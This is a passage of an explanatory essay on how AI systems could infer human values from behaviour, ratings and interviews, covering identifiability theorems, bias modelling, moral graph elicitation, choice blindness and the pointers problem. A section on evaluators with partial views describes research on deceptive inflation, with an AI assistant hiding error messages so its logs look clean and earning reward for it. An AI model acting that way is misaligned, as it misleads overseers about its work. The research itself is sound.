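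A second argument works without the conjecture. Take the sensible pair (p, R) and define a new planner −p, which treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the opposite reward explains Ana's choices equally well. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be only a few symbols longer, and no observation could change the odds between them.

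Physicists can accept this sort of tie. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, and notes that an engineer would get the same answers from either theory. But two theories of Ana's preferences can make the same predictions and still imply opposite actions for her assistant.

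The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character name "0" and every other pair takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as negation, have short programs. This restriction seems fair, because the designer of such a language would already have to know which pair is right. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help either, because the indifferent planner doesn't use its reward function and so runs about as fast as π.

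### When sleep is worth more than scrolling

Nobody seriously thinks Ana is trying to make her life worse, but much more ordinary assumptions about her planner can also reverse the ranking. In the Boltzmann model with β at 1, her 80 evenings of scrolling imply that scrolling is worth ln 4, or 1.39, more to her than going to bed. If scrolling is worth 3, sleep is worth 1.61.

Now suppose that the benefit of sleep arrives the next day, and that at eleven at night Ana gives it only 0.4 of its full value. The same odds then require

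3 − 0.4 × S = 1.39

so S, the full value of sleep, is about 4.03. An assistant that makes this assumption will conclude that she prefers sleep.

| Assumed planner | Value of sleep if scrolling is worth 3 | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, no discount | 1.61 | Scrolling |
| Boltzmann, sleep counted at 0.4 | 4.03 | Sleep |
| Boltzmann in reverse: picks worse options more often | 4.39 | Sleep |
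| Scrolls on 80% of evenings regardless | Anything | Unknown |

The ranking changes when the discount factor falls below about 0.54. At 0.6, sleep is worth 2.69 and scrolling still ranks above it. We cannot determine which figure is right from Ana's evenings, because all four planners predict 80 evenings in 100.

Other choices could help narrow this down. Suppose Ana can set her phone at three in the afternoon to lock itself at eleven. Both pleasures are still hours away, so if she is only tempted at night she will probably set the lock, and if she likes scrolling better she probably won't. But this test works only if we limit ourselves to those two explanations, since the planner that ignores her reward can also set the lock.

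The test also can't establish whether the discount is a mistake. If Ana cares less about tomorrow and would stand by that on reflection, the factor of 0.4 is part of her values, and scrolling is the better choice for her. If the factor belongs to her planner, scrolling is a lapse. Deciding between these readings requires a normative assumption, and most of the disagreement about her evenings is over which assumption to make.

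Discounting also makes the ordinary ambiguity worse. Psychologists often find that people discount hyperbolically, caring much more about whether something comes today or tomorrow than about whether it comes in 30 days or 31. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that we generally cannot infer enough about the reward function from such agents' behaviour to identify the best policy.

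Ana may also have no ranking to recover, like the woman deciding whether to emigrate. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behavioural data cannot reveal when a person has no ranking. With enough data, a system could still learn to imitate Ana's choices in such cases.

### Modelling known biases

One reply is that programmers can build what psychologists already know about people's mistakes into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). To model hyperbolic discounting, they divide the value of an outcome at delay *d* by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* at 1.5, a benefit one step away counts for 0.4 of its value, as in Ana's case.

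Their model includes two types of impatient agent. A naive agent expects to keep its present priorities, while a sophisticated agent foresees that it will be tempted. In their example, both want to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest route there passes a donut shop. The naive agent takes the short route and ends up eating donuts, while the sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program starts by assigning equal probability to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, then calculates how probable each is given the routes it observes.

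In one test, an agent ate at the donut shop on two trips and took the long way to the café on a third. A model without impatience would infer that the agent prefers donuts. The program put the probability that the agent prefers the café at 0.59, because a detour makes little sense for someone who wants donuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. In a separate experiment, 120 people rated explanations based on temptation highest, but they had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café.

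These experiments show that a program can draw conclusions about temptation from very few observations, and that many people draw similar ones. The normative assumption is in the program's list of possible agents. The list includes agents that pursue what they want and sometimes fail, but none that pursue the opposite of what they want. The program also treats an agent's undiscounted utilities as what the agent really prefers.

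An observer who assumes the correct bias can learn more from a person's mistake than from a sensible choice. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with a reward on either side. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from that choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer can learn from this only by knowing that the person is an optimist.

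Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that accounted for impatience but not for people's tendency to underestimate how long things take might infer that she enjoys writing at night. The paper adds that nobody would want the system to delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again. A list of known biases always leaves room for this kind of error, since psychologists may not have found them all.

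### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner along with the reward. They used a neural network as the planner and began by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who consistently minimises a reward also plans in the same way every time. They needed a further assumption, and tried two. In one version, they first gave the program tasks along with the demonstrator's reward. In the other, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted it to fit the demonstrations.

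They tested these methods on 12 types of simulated agent, including impatient, overconfident and short-sighted ones, moving around small grids. After each method inferred a reward function, the researchers calculated how much an optimal planner would earn by pursuing it, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| What the program assumed | Average reward earned |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
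| The agent follows the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Rewards known for some tasks, planner learned from them | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but using a neural network reduced performance. When the agents really were optimal, an exact model of optimal planning recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the method with known rewards. The same exact model recovered only 8.7% when the agents followed the Boltzmann model, so being exact helps only if the model is right. Shah and colleagues tested no human demonstrators, and people probably change how they plan between tasks more than these programs did.

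The program in the bottom row, which had no starting assumption about rationality, recovered almost none of the reward, yet it predicted the agents' moves better than the other methods for all 12 types. For optimal agents, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the same method when it started by assuming that agents were near-optimal. A company choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would pick the one that had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted.

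A close fit to a person's choices does not show that the standard noisy-choice model describes how she chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, with a suitable reward, a maximum-entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If she does not choose as the model assumes, that reward may differ from her own.

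Both versions that worked rely on a normative assumption. In one, someone had to supply the known rewards, and the other starts by assuming that people mostly succeed in getting what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more realistic constraint, resource rationality, which assumes that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. They hope this would limit which errors a system can attribute to people. It would exclude the Ana who minimises her reward, but someone would still have to decide whether scrolling is a low-effort way to unwind or a failure to stop.

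This hardly matters for many jobs. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare machine-learning methods with their counterparts in economics and find that both fields infer preferences by assuming that people choose rationally. They describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Assuming rational choice does little harm there, because most travellers want to arrive soon. It is much less safe for Ana's evenings, where people disagree about what the mistake is.

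### Where people get their assumptions

People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree must share assumptions that they could not have derived from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone. But people do not always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational.

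De Font-Reaulx uses an example to show how prior information about a person's values and beliefs makes their choices less ambiguous. If a system has already learned that Ben hates anchovies, and he takes a can of them off the shelf, it can infer that he meant to take tuna. But the system must have learned about Ben's hatred of anchovies somehow, perhaps from seeing him leave them on his plate, and that inference assumed that he acts to get what he wants. De Font-Reaulx makes this assumption openly and extends it from actions to values, so his proposal depends on a normative assumption.

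Looking inside a person's brain to learn their goals also requires interpretation. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls instead of folding. She may want the money and be judging her odds from the cards. Or she may want to charm her opponent Bob by letting him win, and be judging her odds from how confident he looks. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see how she was estimating the odds. With a human Alice, someone would first have to work out which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

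Language models offer a more practical source of assumptions. They learn from novels, advice columns and arguments in which people explain each other's behaviour, so a chatbot told about Ana will probably suggest that she finds it hard to put her phone down, and is unlikely to suggest that she hates everything she does. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about systems that have only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. The models' training text also contains people's judgements of behaviour, and a developer who relies on them adopts the writers' normative assumptions. Those assumptions should be enough to rule out the absurd explanations, but they help less when the writers disagree, as they do about whether someone who enjoys her evenings online is wasting them. A model may also fail to apply what it has learned, as Ashkinaze and colleagues found when models relied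 on formal prose and ignored the value behind the choices.

Ana says she wants to be asleep by eleven, but her statement doesn't supply the missing assumption on its own. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, saying so is one more action in π, and a system needs a planner for speech to interpret it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the Boltzmann model to speech and stated preferences, which amounts to assuming that people tend to say what serves their aims. Ana's aim may be to tell her assistant what she wants, or to sound like someone who goes to bed on time. Taking her at her word is therefore also a normative assumption, though most people would accept it more readily than any particular figure for her discount rate.

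## Asking people what they value

Ana's assistant could also ask her about her evenings. She can say which were lapses, and she can compare whole lives she will never get to choose between. But many researchers have distrusted such answers. According to *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), economists have often dismissed stated preferences in favour of what people do in markets, and psychologists have long struggled with how often people's statements fail to predict their behaviour.

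Ana's answers can be of several types. When she says that she wants to be asleep by eleven, she reports a preference. When she adds that she wants to be patient with her children at breakfast, she gives a reason for it. If she thinks it over and says that she stands by the plan, she endorses the preference on reflection. (Some philosophers go further and ask what she would want if she were better informed.)

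Her report may be out of date, or she may be saying what sounds respectable. How reliable her reason is depends on what the assistant asked. "Why did you scroll last night?" is about the cause of a choice, while "Why eleven?" is about the justification for a plan, and she may know the justification much better than the cause.

### A utility function from small comparisons

Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers behind the theorem about irrational agents, concluded that a definition of preference has to rest on something other than behaviour. He proposes looking for preferences in people's mental models, the pictures of the world they use to imagine what might happen. Someone still has to decide that these features of a mind count as preferences, which Armstrong acknowledges is a normative assumption.

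His procedure starts with one person at one time and ends with a utility function:

1. Collect the person's partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, with everything else held fixed, such as being rich rather than poor. The obvious way to bring one out is a short hypothetical question. Long conversations are riskier, because they can create the preferences they ask about.
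2. Give each partial preference a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. Preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, get less weight.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to cases the person has not considered. A fear of being mugged might become an aversion to violence and theft in general.
4. Use the person's preferences about her own preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, to raise or lower the weights. Someone who wishes she were more generous gives extra weight to her generous impulses.
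5. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them up.

When there are several levels of meta-preference, the procedure works from the top down. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic commentary, describes it as combining the preferences on one level, using the result to update the procedure, and then moving to the next level.

Suppose Ana gives the fun of scrolling a weight of 3, feeling rested 1, and being patient at breakfast 1.5. Scrolling then beats going to bed by 0.5. If she also wishes her phone had less of a hold on her, and that wish cuts the weight of the fun by a third, to 2, bed wins by 0.5. Bed wins whenever the cut exceeds one sixth, so the assistant has to know fairly precisely how much such a wish should count. Armstrong does not let meta-preferences win automatically, since a vague wish to be consistent should not override a strong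 love for a particular person. He grants that designers could combine the weights in many ways, and hopes that all of them would avoid disaster.

Armstrong knows that people don't have utility functions. He wants to give them one because he expects a utility function to stay the same when a system modifies itself, while messier preferences would drift. But the proposal is far from working software. Nobody can yet read mental models from a brain, and the third step may need more than statistics. One reader objected that he values conscious experiences but cannot tell which physical systems have them, so he doesn't know how to extend his own preference. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve this. He later worked through a simple case in *Full toy model for preference learning* and came to suspect that there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

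### An interview about what matters

One method that researchers have tried on people starts from what a person pays attention to when she chooses well. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend looks for a place that is open and allows some intimacy. Only intimacy is a value by this definition, because she cherishes it.

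They call their method moral graph elicitation, and they tried it on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation:

1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent has a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. The last asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used.
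2. An interviewing program built on GPT-4, a language model, asks what a chatbot should consider when it replies. If the participant offers a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the program can ask what good the rule protects, when she has lived by it herself, or what someone she admires would pay attention to.
3. The program sets aside criteria that are only means to an end and writes the others on a "values card", which the participant edits until she is satisfied.
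4. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one card's value to another's. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. If a majority agrees, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context where it applies.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, perhaps because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with something else that matters. Participants agreed, for example, that helping users put their own understanding into words is wiser than giving them a list of diverse viewpoints.

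Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them, to find the wisest values in a context. If one participant says value A is wiser than value B, and another says value D is wiser than A, the support A gained over B also counts towards D. A simple count of votes would not carry that support over to D.

The interview took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. On the abortion question, women who had had or considered an abortion most often described a value called "Informed Autonomy". That value rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants took part, although it slipped slightly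 when the researchers counted direct votes. This suggests the method can pick out relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance, but the evidence comes from only one value on one question.

The agreement about wisdom is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and participants may have been responding partly to good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Asking GPT-4 for a second story about each pair of values, with the move reversed, would help test this. The researchers also tested whether values apply beyond the question that prompted them, and found that participants approved of cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). They read this as a sign that the values generalise, but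 it could also mean that most of the cards sounded agreeable whatever the question was.

### Choosing the next question

The interviewing program in that experiment followed a set of suggested strategies. A language model could also choose each question by estimating how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about what the person values. It would list some hypotheses about her values, give each a probability, and predict how she would answer each possible question if a given hypothesis were true. It would then ask the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, update the probabilities using her answer, and repeat.

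The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each hypothesis. The expected gain from a question *q* is

Gain(q) = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the assistant thinks Ana is equally likely to want her sleep for her health or for her children's sake, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Asking whether she wants to be asleep by eleven would teach it nothing, because she would say yes in both cases. It would learn more by asking whether she would keep to eleven if the children were away for a week. If she would say yes 90% of the time when her reason is health and 10% of the time when it is the children, her answer would reduce the assistant's uncertainty by 0.53 bits on average.

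The estimate depends on how the assistant expects people to answer. Suppose Ana is embarrassed to admit she would stay up, so she would say yes 60% of the time even if her only reason is the children. The expected gain then falls to 0.09 bits. An assistant that overlooks her embarrassment will become too confident about her reason, much as a system does when it assumes the wrong planner. A question can also reduce uncertainty without being worth asking. If the assistant is only going to dim the screen at half past ten, it doesn't matter which reason is right.

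The list of hypotheses is a harder problem, because the program can't discover a value that it never considered. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so anyone who asks people about their preferences needs some theory of what values are to choose which comparisons to ask about. To find out whether someone cares about integrity, for example, an interviewer might ask about telling the truth when it is unkind, or keeping a promise under pressure. An interviewer who didn't already understand integrity would not know that these questions test for it.

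### What a list of preferences leaves out

Edelman and colleagues think this theory should be part of the model itself, and propose what they call thick models of value. A list of preferences records that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. It also leaves out her reasons, just as the utility function could not record why Miriam wanted her vaccine. Social meaning is also hard to represent this way. People bow or applaud to show respect, but a list can only record that they like doing so or expect to gain by it.

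Economists have tried to correct preferences by excluding choices that people make under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that we cannot tell from the preferences themselves which conditions to exclude, so these corrections rely on outside judgements about what is good for people.

Writing values down in ordinary language preserves the reasons behind them but leaves too much open to interpretation. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to "be helpful to users" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It might decide that the helpful response is to give the answers, to refuse, or to explain the ideas without giving answers, because the instruction does not settle how being helpful relates to learning or honesty. People who write such instructions also tend to offer slogans, which can express either a considered position or loyalty to a group.

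A thick model restricts what can count as a value without listing the right ones, rather as a grammar restricts sentences without deciding what people talk about. Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to do this:

- **By subject or format:** the model admits only criteria that are part of living well, and leaves out mere means such as acquiring wealth.
- **By connection to practice:** a norm has to be one that a community really accepts, and a value has to come from dealing with moral situations.
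- **By function:** values are considerations that stay useful across many points of view, as honesty does.
- **By improvement:** a new value has to correct an error in an old one, or explain when each of two conflicting values should come first.

They hope such models will resist distortion, represent shared values better, and extend to new situations. Moral graph elicitation is their main working example, and they acknowledge the approach is still mostly theoretical.

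These restrictions affect content more than the comparison with grammar suggests. An interviewer who assumes that wealth is only a means will keep questioning someone who values it for its own sake until that person names something else. Edelman and colleagues also want to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. That would help Ana if her scrolling is an addiction, but if it is her only hour to herself, the same model might discard something she cares about. Like the repaired preferences, the model involves a judgement about her life, but the judgement is explicit, so people can dispute it.

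### How well people know their own choices

All these methods depend on people's ability to describe their own minds. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices. Wu (2026) recounts one of their experiments in *Aligning to Illusions*. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist.

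This type of result shows that many people in a group were mistaken, but not which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify the individuals who were mistaken. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

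Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of the 354 trials where the pictures were switched, or 13%. Counting those reported later, they detected at most 26% of the switches. The detection rate was no different for pairs that looked less alike. Participants explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their real ones. Some praised features that only the face they had not chosen had. Others gave a reason that fitted their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

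People may not care much about attractive strangers, so the same group tested other choices. For *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), they asked 180 supermarket shoppers to compare jams by taste and teas by smell. The jars had a lid at each end and a different product in each half. In the 2012 study, Hall and colleagues asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements, so someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now seemed to want to permit it.

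Several later studies used similar methods. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the face experiment on computers in Singapore. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) and, in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) altered people's answers about politics. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and switched 200 of their choices before the participants explained them.

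| What the experimenters switched | Switches that participants noticed |
|---|---|
| Faces, Sweden | 13% at once, at most 26% in all |
| Jam, Sweden | 14% at once, 33% in all |
| Tea, Sweden | 14% at once, 32% in all |
| Moral opinions, Sweden | 41% at once, 47% in all |
| Faces, Singapore | 17% at once |
| Political opinions, United States | 12% in one experiment, 41% in another |
| Political opinions, Argentina | 40% |
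| Chatbot answers | 9% |

The effect is robust, but its size varies widely. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that this may be related to how plausible a switch seems to participants. They noticed fewer changes on paper than in an experiment where a switch would have seemed less like magic. Few people expect answers on paper to change, so participants may have concluded that the answers in front of them were their own.

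Some people may also notice a switch and keep quiet. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), about 10% of the adolescents noticed at once, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. Some may have said so only to avoid looking foolish, so the true rate could be anywhere between these figures.

Caring about a question seems to help people notice that their answer has been changed, though not reliably. In the moral survey, people with more extreme ratings were more likely to correct a reversal, but participants still missed about 31% of the reversals at the very ends of the scale. People who believed they had strong moral opinions were no more likely to correct a reversal. In the supermarket, shoppers who were going to take their chosen tea home noticed fewer switches than the others (20% compared with 46%), the opposite of what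 the researchers expected.

Because 91% of the switches in Wu's study went unnoticed, a rater's explanation is weak evidence of why she chose an answer, or even of which answer she chose. This does not mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, since companies that collect ratings of chatbot answers do not switch them.

### When a report settles the matter

An assistant might not need to know what causes Ana's choices, however, if it only needs to know what she stands by. A shopper who chooses the stockings on the right because of their position, but says she chose them for their finer knit, is wrong about why she chose them. She may still be right that she wants a fine knit, and an assistant that buys her next pair should look for one and ignore position. Similarly, patience at breakfast can be a good reason for Ana to go to bed even if it has never caused her to do so.

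A person also has a different kind of authority over what she endorses than over what caused her choices. Her account of why she chose something is one piece of evidence among several, and psychologists can show by experiment that it is wrong. But when Ana thinks about her evenings and concludes that eleven is right, she is making up her mind, and she has the final say on what she concluded.

This reply works well against the stockings experiment but less well against the moral survey. Hall and colleagues asked people what they believed was right, which is a question about endorsement, but participants still accepted about half of the reversed statements and often argued coherently for them. If each answer is authoritative, some participants endorsed a ban on mass surveillance and, a few minutes later, endorsed the surveillance. Ana may have the final say on what she thinks now, but an assistant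 that locks her phone every night for a year needs an answer she will keep endorsing throughout that year.

The evidence on how long such changes last is mixed. In Singapore, people's preferences shifted towards the faces they were led to believe they had chosen, but the shift lasted only minutes. None of the Argentine participants who had a candidate in mind changed their voting intention, but Wu cites an experiment in which reversing people's political answers did change how they intended to vote. An assistant could guard against short-lived changes by asking Ana again a week later, in different words.

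A person has authority over whether accuracy matters to her, but not over whether an answer is accurate. One of Wu's participants chose a sensible answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the answers were switched, the participant praised the other one as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet. The reply also fails if the interviewer suggested the idea to the person.

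Moral graph elicitation raises a similar doubt, because GPT-4 drafted the cards that participants accepted as their own values. Klingefjord and colleagues could check this by showing some participants a card from someone else's interview. If about half of them accepted it, as people did with their reversed opinions, the finding that 89% felt well represented would be weak evidence that the cards captured their values.

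## Values about the world and the person's beliefs about it

Someone can know what she wants and still be wrong about which option would give it to her. Suppose Ana is choosing a care home for her father. She wants him to be comfortable and the staff to treat him kindly, and she would say the same next week or next year. She visits two homes and prefers home X, because she doesn't know that its night staff leave residents waiting an hour for help. An assistant could book X, which is what she wants given her beliefs, or it could look for somewhere better, which is what she would want if she knew the facts.

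The facts seem the obvious choice, because Ana wants her father to be well treated, and merely believing that he is would not fulfill that wish. Anyone who thinks that only experience matters will disagree, and philosophers test that view by imagining a machine that supplies perfect illusions. But an assistant that goes by the facts has to work out which facts her wish is about, which is harder than it sounds.

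### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI system that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a distant country, but none of the pictures shows it. He ranks that world about the same as a peaceful one, although he would much prefer the peaceful one. When a picture of another world shows a mass grave, probably in a news broadcast, he ranks that world low. The system may conclude that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

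The genocide is a latent variable for him, meaning something in his picture of the world that he never observes directly. Another person's happiness is one too, because he sees only a smile, which could be forced. Wentworth argues that people's values are mostly functions of latent variables, and that people care about the true state of these things, not their own estimates. Wentworth calls the resulting difficulty the pointers problem. To Ana, "kindness" seems to refer to something real in the care home, and a system meant to help her has to find out what, if anything, the word refers to.

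What Ana cares about may match nothing in the system's picture of the world, which might consist of staff rotas, sensor readings and invoices. She may never have estimated it herself either, because to make a decision she only has to work out what the decision would change. If the value of the world to her is a sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …, and her choice affects only x₃, she can ignore every other term. She can therefore care about the residents of a home she will never hear of, although nothing she does will ever reveal that she cares. We also can't count on her finding out later whether she got what she wanted. In Wentworth's example, someone pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft that is leaving the solar system. They would mind if the engraver left it off, but they might never know.

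Suppose the system asks people to rank descriptions of its possible actions instead of pictures. This would work if people could foresee everything each action leads to, but they can't, and some actions may not fit their understanding of the world at all. Wentworth gives the example of explaining genetic engineering to someone who lived before modern science.

If the system plans with Ana's picture of the world, it will repeat her mistakes about home X, but if it plans with its own, the things she cares about may not appear there. Wentworth thinks this is sometimes solvable, because some concepts track patterns that any good observer would notice. Examining one tree tells you a lot about other trees, so even an alien would probably end up with a concept of trees close to ours. The concept of a ghost tracks no such pattern, and kindness is presumably somewhere in between.

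### Two care homes

Suppose Ana gives each home up to 7 points for kindness and up to 3 for comfort. She can judge comfort on a visit, but she has to guess at kindness.

| Home | Kindness as she sees it | Actual kindness | Comfort | Her rating | What she would give it if she knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 |

A system trained to predict her ratings picks X, whereas one that tracks what she cares about picks Y. Picking Y requires three pieces of information.

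The AI system needs her concept of kindness. If she means that carers take their time and talk to her father while they wash him, a good safety record is a poor substitute. The system also needs information about how kindness in this sense relates to things it can check, such as how long staff take to answer a call bell at three in the morning and how many of them leave each year, and about how she arrived at her ratings. If the manager of X showed her round on a Sunday afternoon after a week's notice, her 6 for kindness is good evidence about Sunday afternoons but not about nights.

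Even a system with access to the bell records has to learn how much kindness matters to her compared with comfort, and her ratings are its evidence for that.

### Learning from evaluators who see only part of what happened

Companies that train AI systems on human ratings face the same difficulty whenever a system does some of its work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case mathematically. Their evaluator sees an observation *o*, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the full history *s* that produced it. If G(s) is how good a history really is by her own values, she rates the observation at

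Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where B(s | o) is the probability she gives to *s* after seeing *o*. Standard training ignores this step and treats her rating as a verdict on what happened, so the system learns to produce histories that look good to her.

Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, this leads to at least one of two faults whenever the behaviour that looks best to her differs from the behaviour that is best. In the first, deceptive inflation, the system makes her overestimate its results more than the best behaviour would, and scores higher with her. In their example, an AI assistant installing software can add a command that hides error messages. If the evaluator thinks this trick is unlikely, she prefers the clean log, and training rewards the trick. In the second, overjustification, the system makes her underestimate its results less than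 the best behaviour would, but does worse by her real values. For example, an evaluator who is too suspicious of short logs will teach the assistant to print long ones that she doesn't want to read. Similarly, carers in a care home might write reports for families in the time they used to spend sitting with residents.

A system that knows an evaluator's beliefs and allows for them may still be unable to recover her values. Suppose an empty bell log means either that nobody needed help or that somebody switched the bells off. Ana thinks these are equally likely and rates the log at 5. The system can infer that the two cases have an average value of 5 to her, but she might value the first at 8 and the second at 2, or the reverse. If nothing she ever sees lets her tell the cases apart, her feedback can't settle which is right, and if the reverse is true, the best home is one that switches its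 bells off. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, and show that it is absent in some situations and dangerous in others.

They also ran four small tests with a simulated evaluator. Standard training never produced the best behaviour, while training that allowed for the evaluator's beliefs produced it in three. In one of those three, some ambiguity remained according to the theory, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, which is reassuring because nobody will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly.

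However, hardly anyone forms probabilities over whole histories. In their later paper on modelling human beliefs, Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as kindness and comfort. The value of what happened is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person cares about it. Her rating is the same sum, calculated from the features she believes are present.

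Applied to Ana's two ratings, with *k* for the worth of a point of kindness and *c* for a point of comfort, their model gives

- 6k + 3c = 9 for home X
- 5k + 2c = 7 for home Y

The solution, k = 1 and c = 1, is correct. A system that assumed she had seen the facts would put the actual figures on the left, giving k + 3c = 9 and 6k + 2c = 7. It would get about 0.19 for k and 2.94 for c, and conclude that a point of comfort matters to her almost 16 times as much as a point of kindness. It would score a well-furnished home with no kindness at 8.8, when Ana would give it 3. Knowing more than she does makes this system worse at learning her values, because it assumes she knows the same things.

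The method also needs sufficiently varied ratings. Lang and Forré describe someone who rates computer code and never notices a security flaw in the samples she sees. Her ratings would be the same whether she hated such flaws or loved them, so a system could learn to put flaws in. Adding one sample in which she spots a flaw removes the ambiguity, even if she still misses the flaw in another, as long as the system knows which one she missed. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features she believes she has seen can be scaled and added to make up every combination that can occur. Ana therefore has to recognise neglect some of the time, though not every time.

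Someone still has to supply the features and the evaluator's beliefs about them. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal workings of a capable AI model to represent what happened, and an altered copy of the model to represent what the evaluator thinks happened. The copy might be told to think like a typical evaluator, or it might come from an earlier stage of training, in the hope that it would share the evaluator's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it. They worry that such instructions may change what a model writes without changing how it represents things internally.

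### Inferring mistaken beliefs from behaviour

A person's actions can also be evidence of what she believes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, watch people perform tasks whose goals are already known, and look for beliefs about how the world works that would make the people's actions close to optimal. They then keep those beliefs fixed and use them to infer what people are trying to do in new tasks.

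Reddy and colleagues use several tasks with known goals because, with only one, the program could explain anything a person does by attributing to her the belief that every action takes her straight to the target. They report that learning the right beliefs is usually too difficult in practice when the goals are unknown. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since any choice of care home is consistent with any goal if we can attribute whatever beliefs we like to the person choosing.

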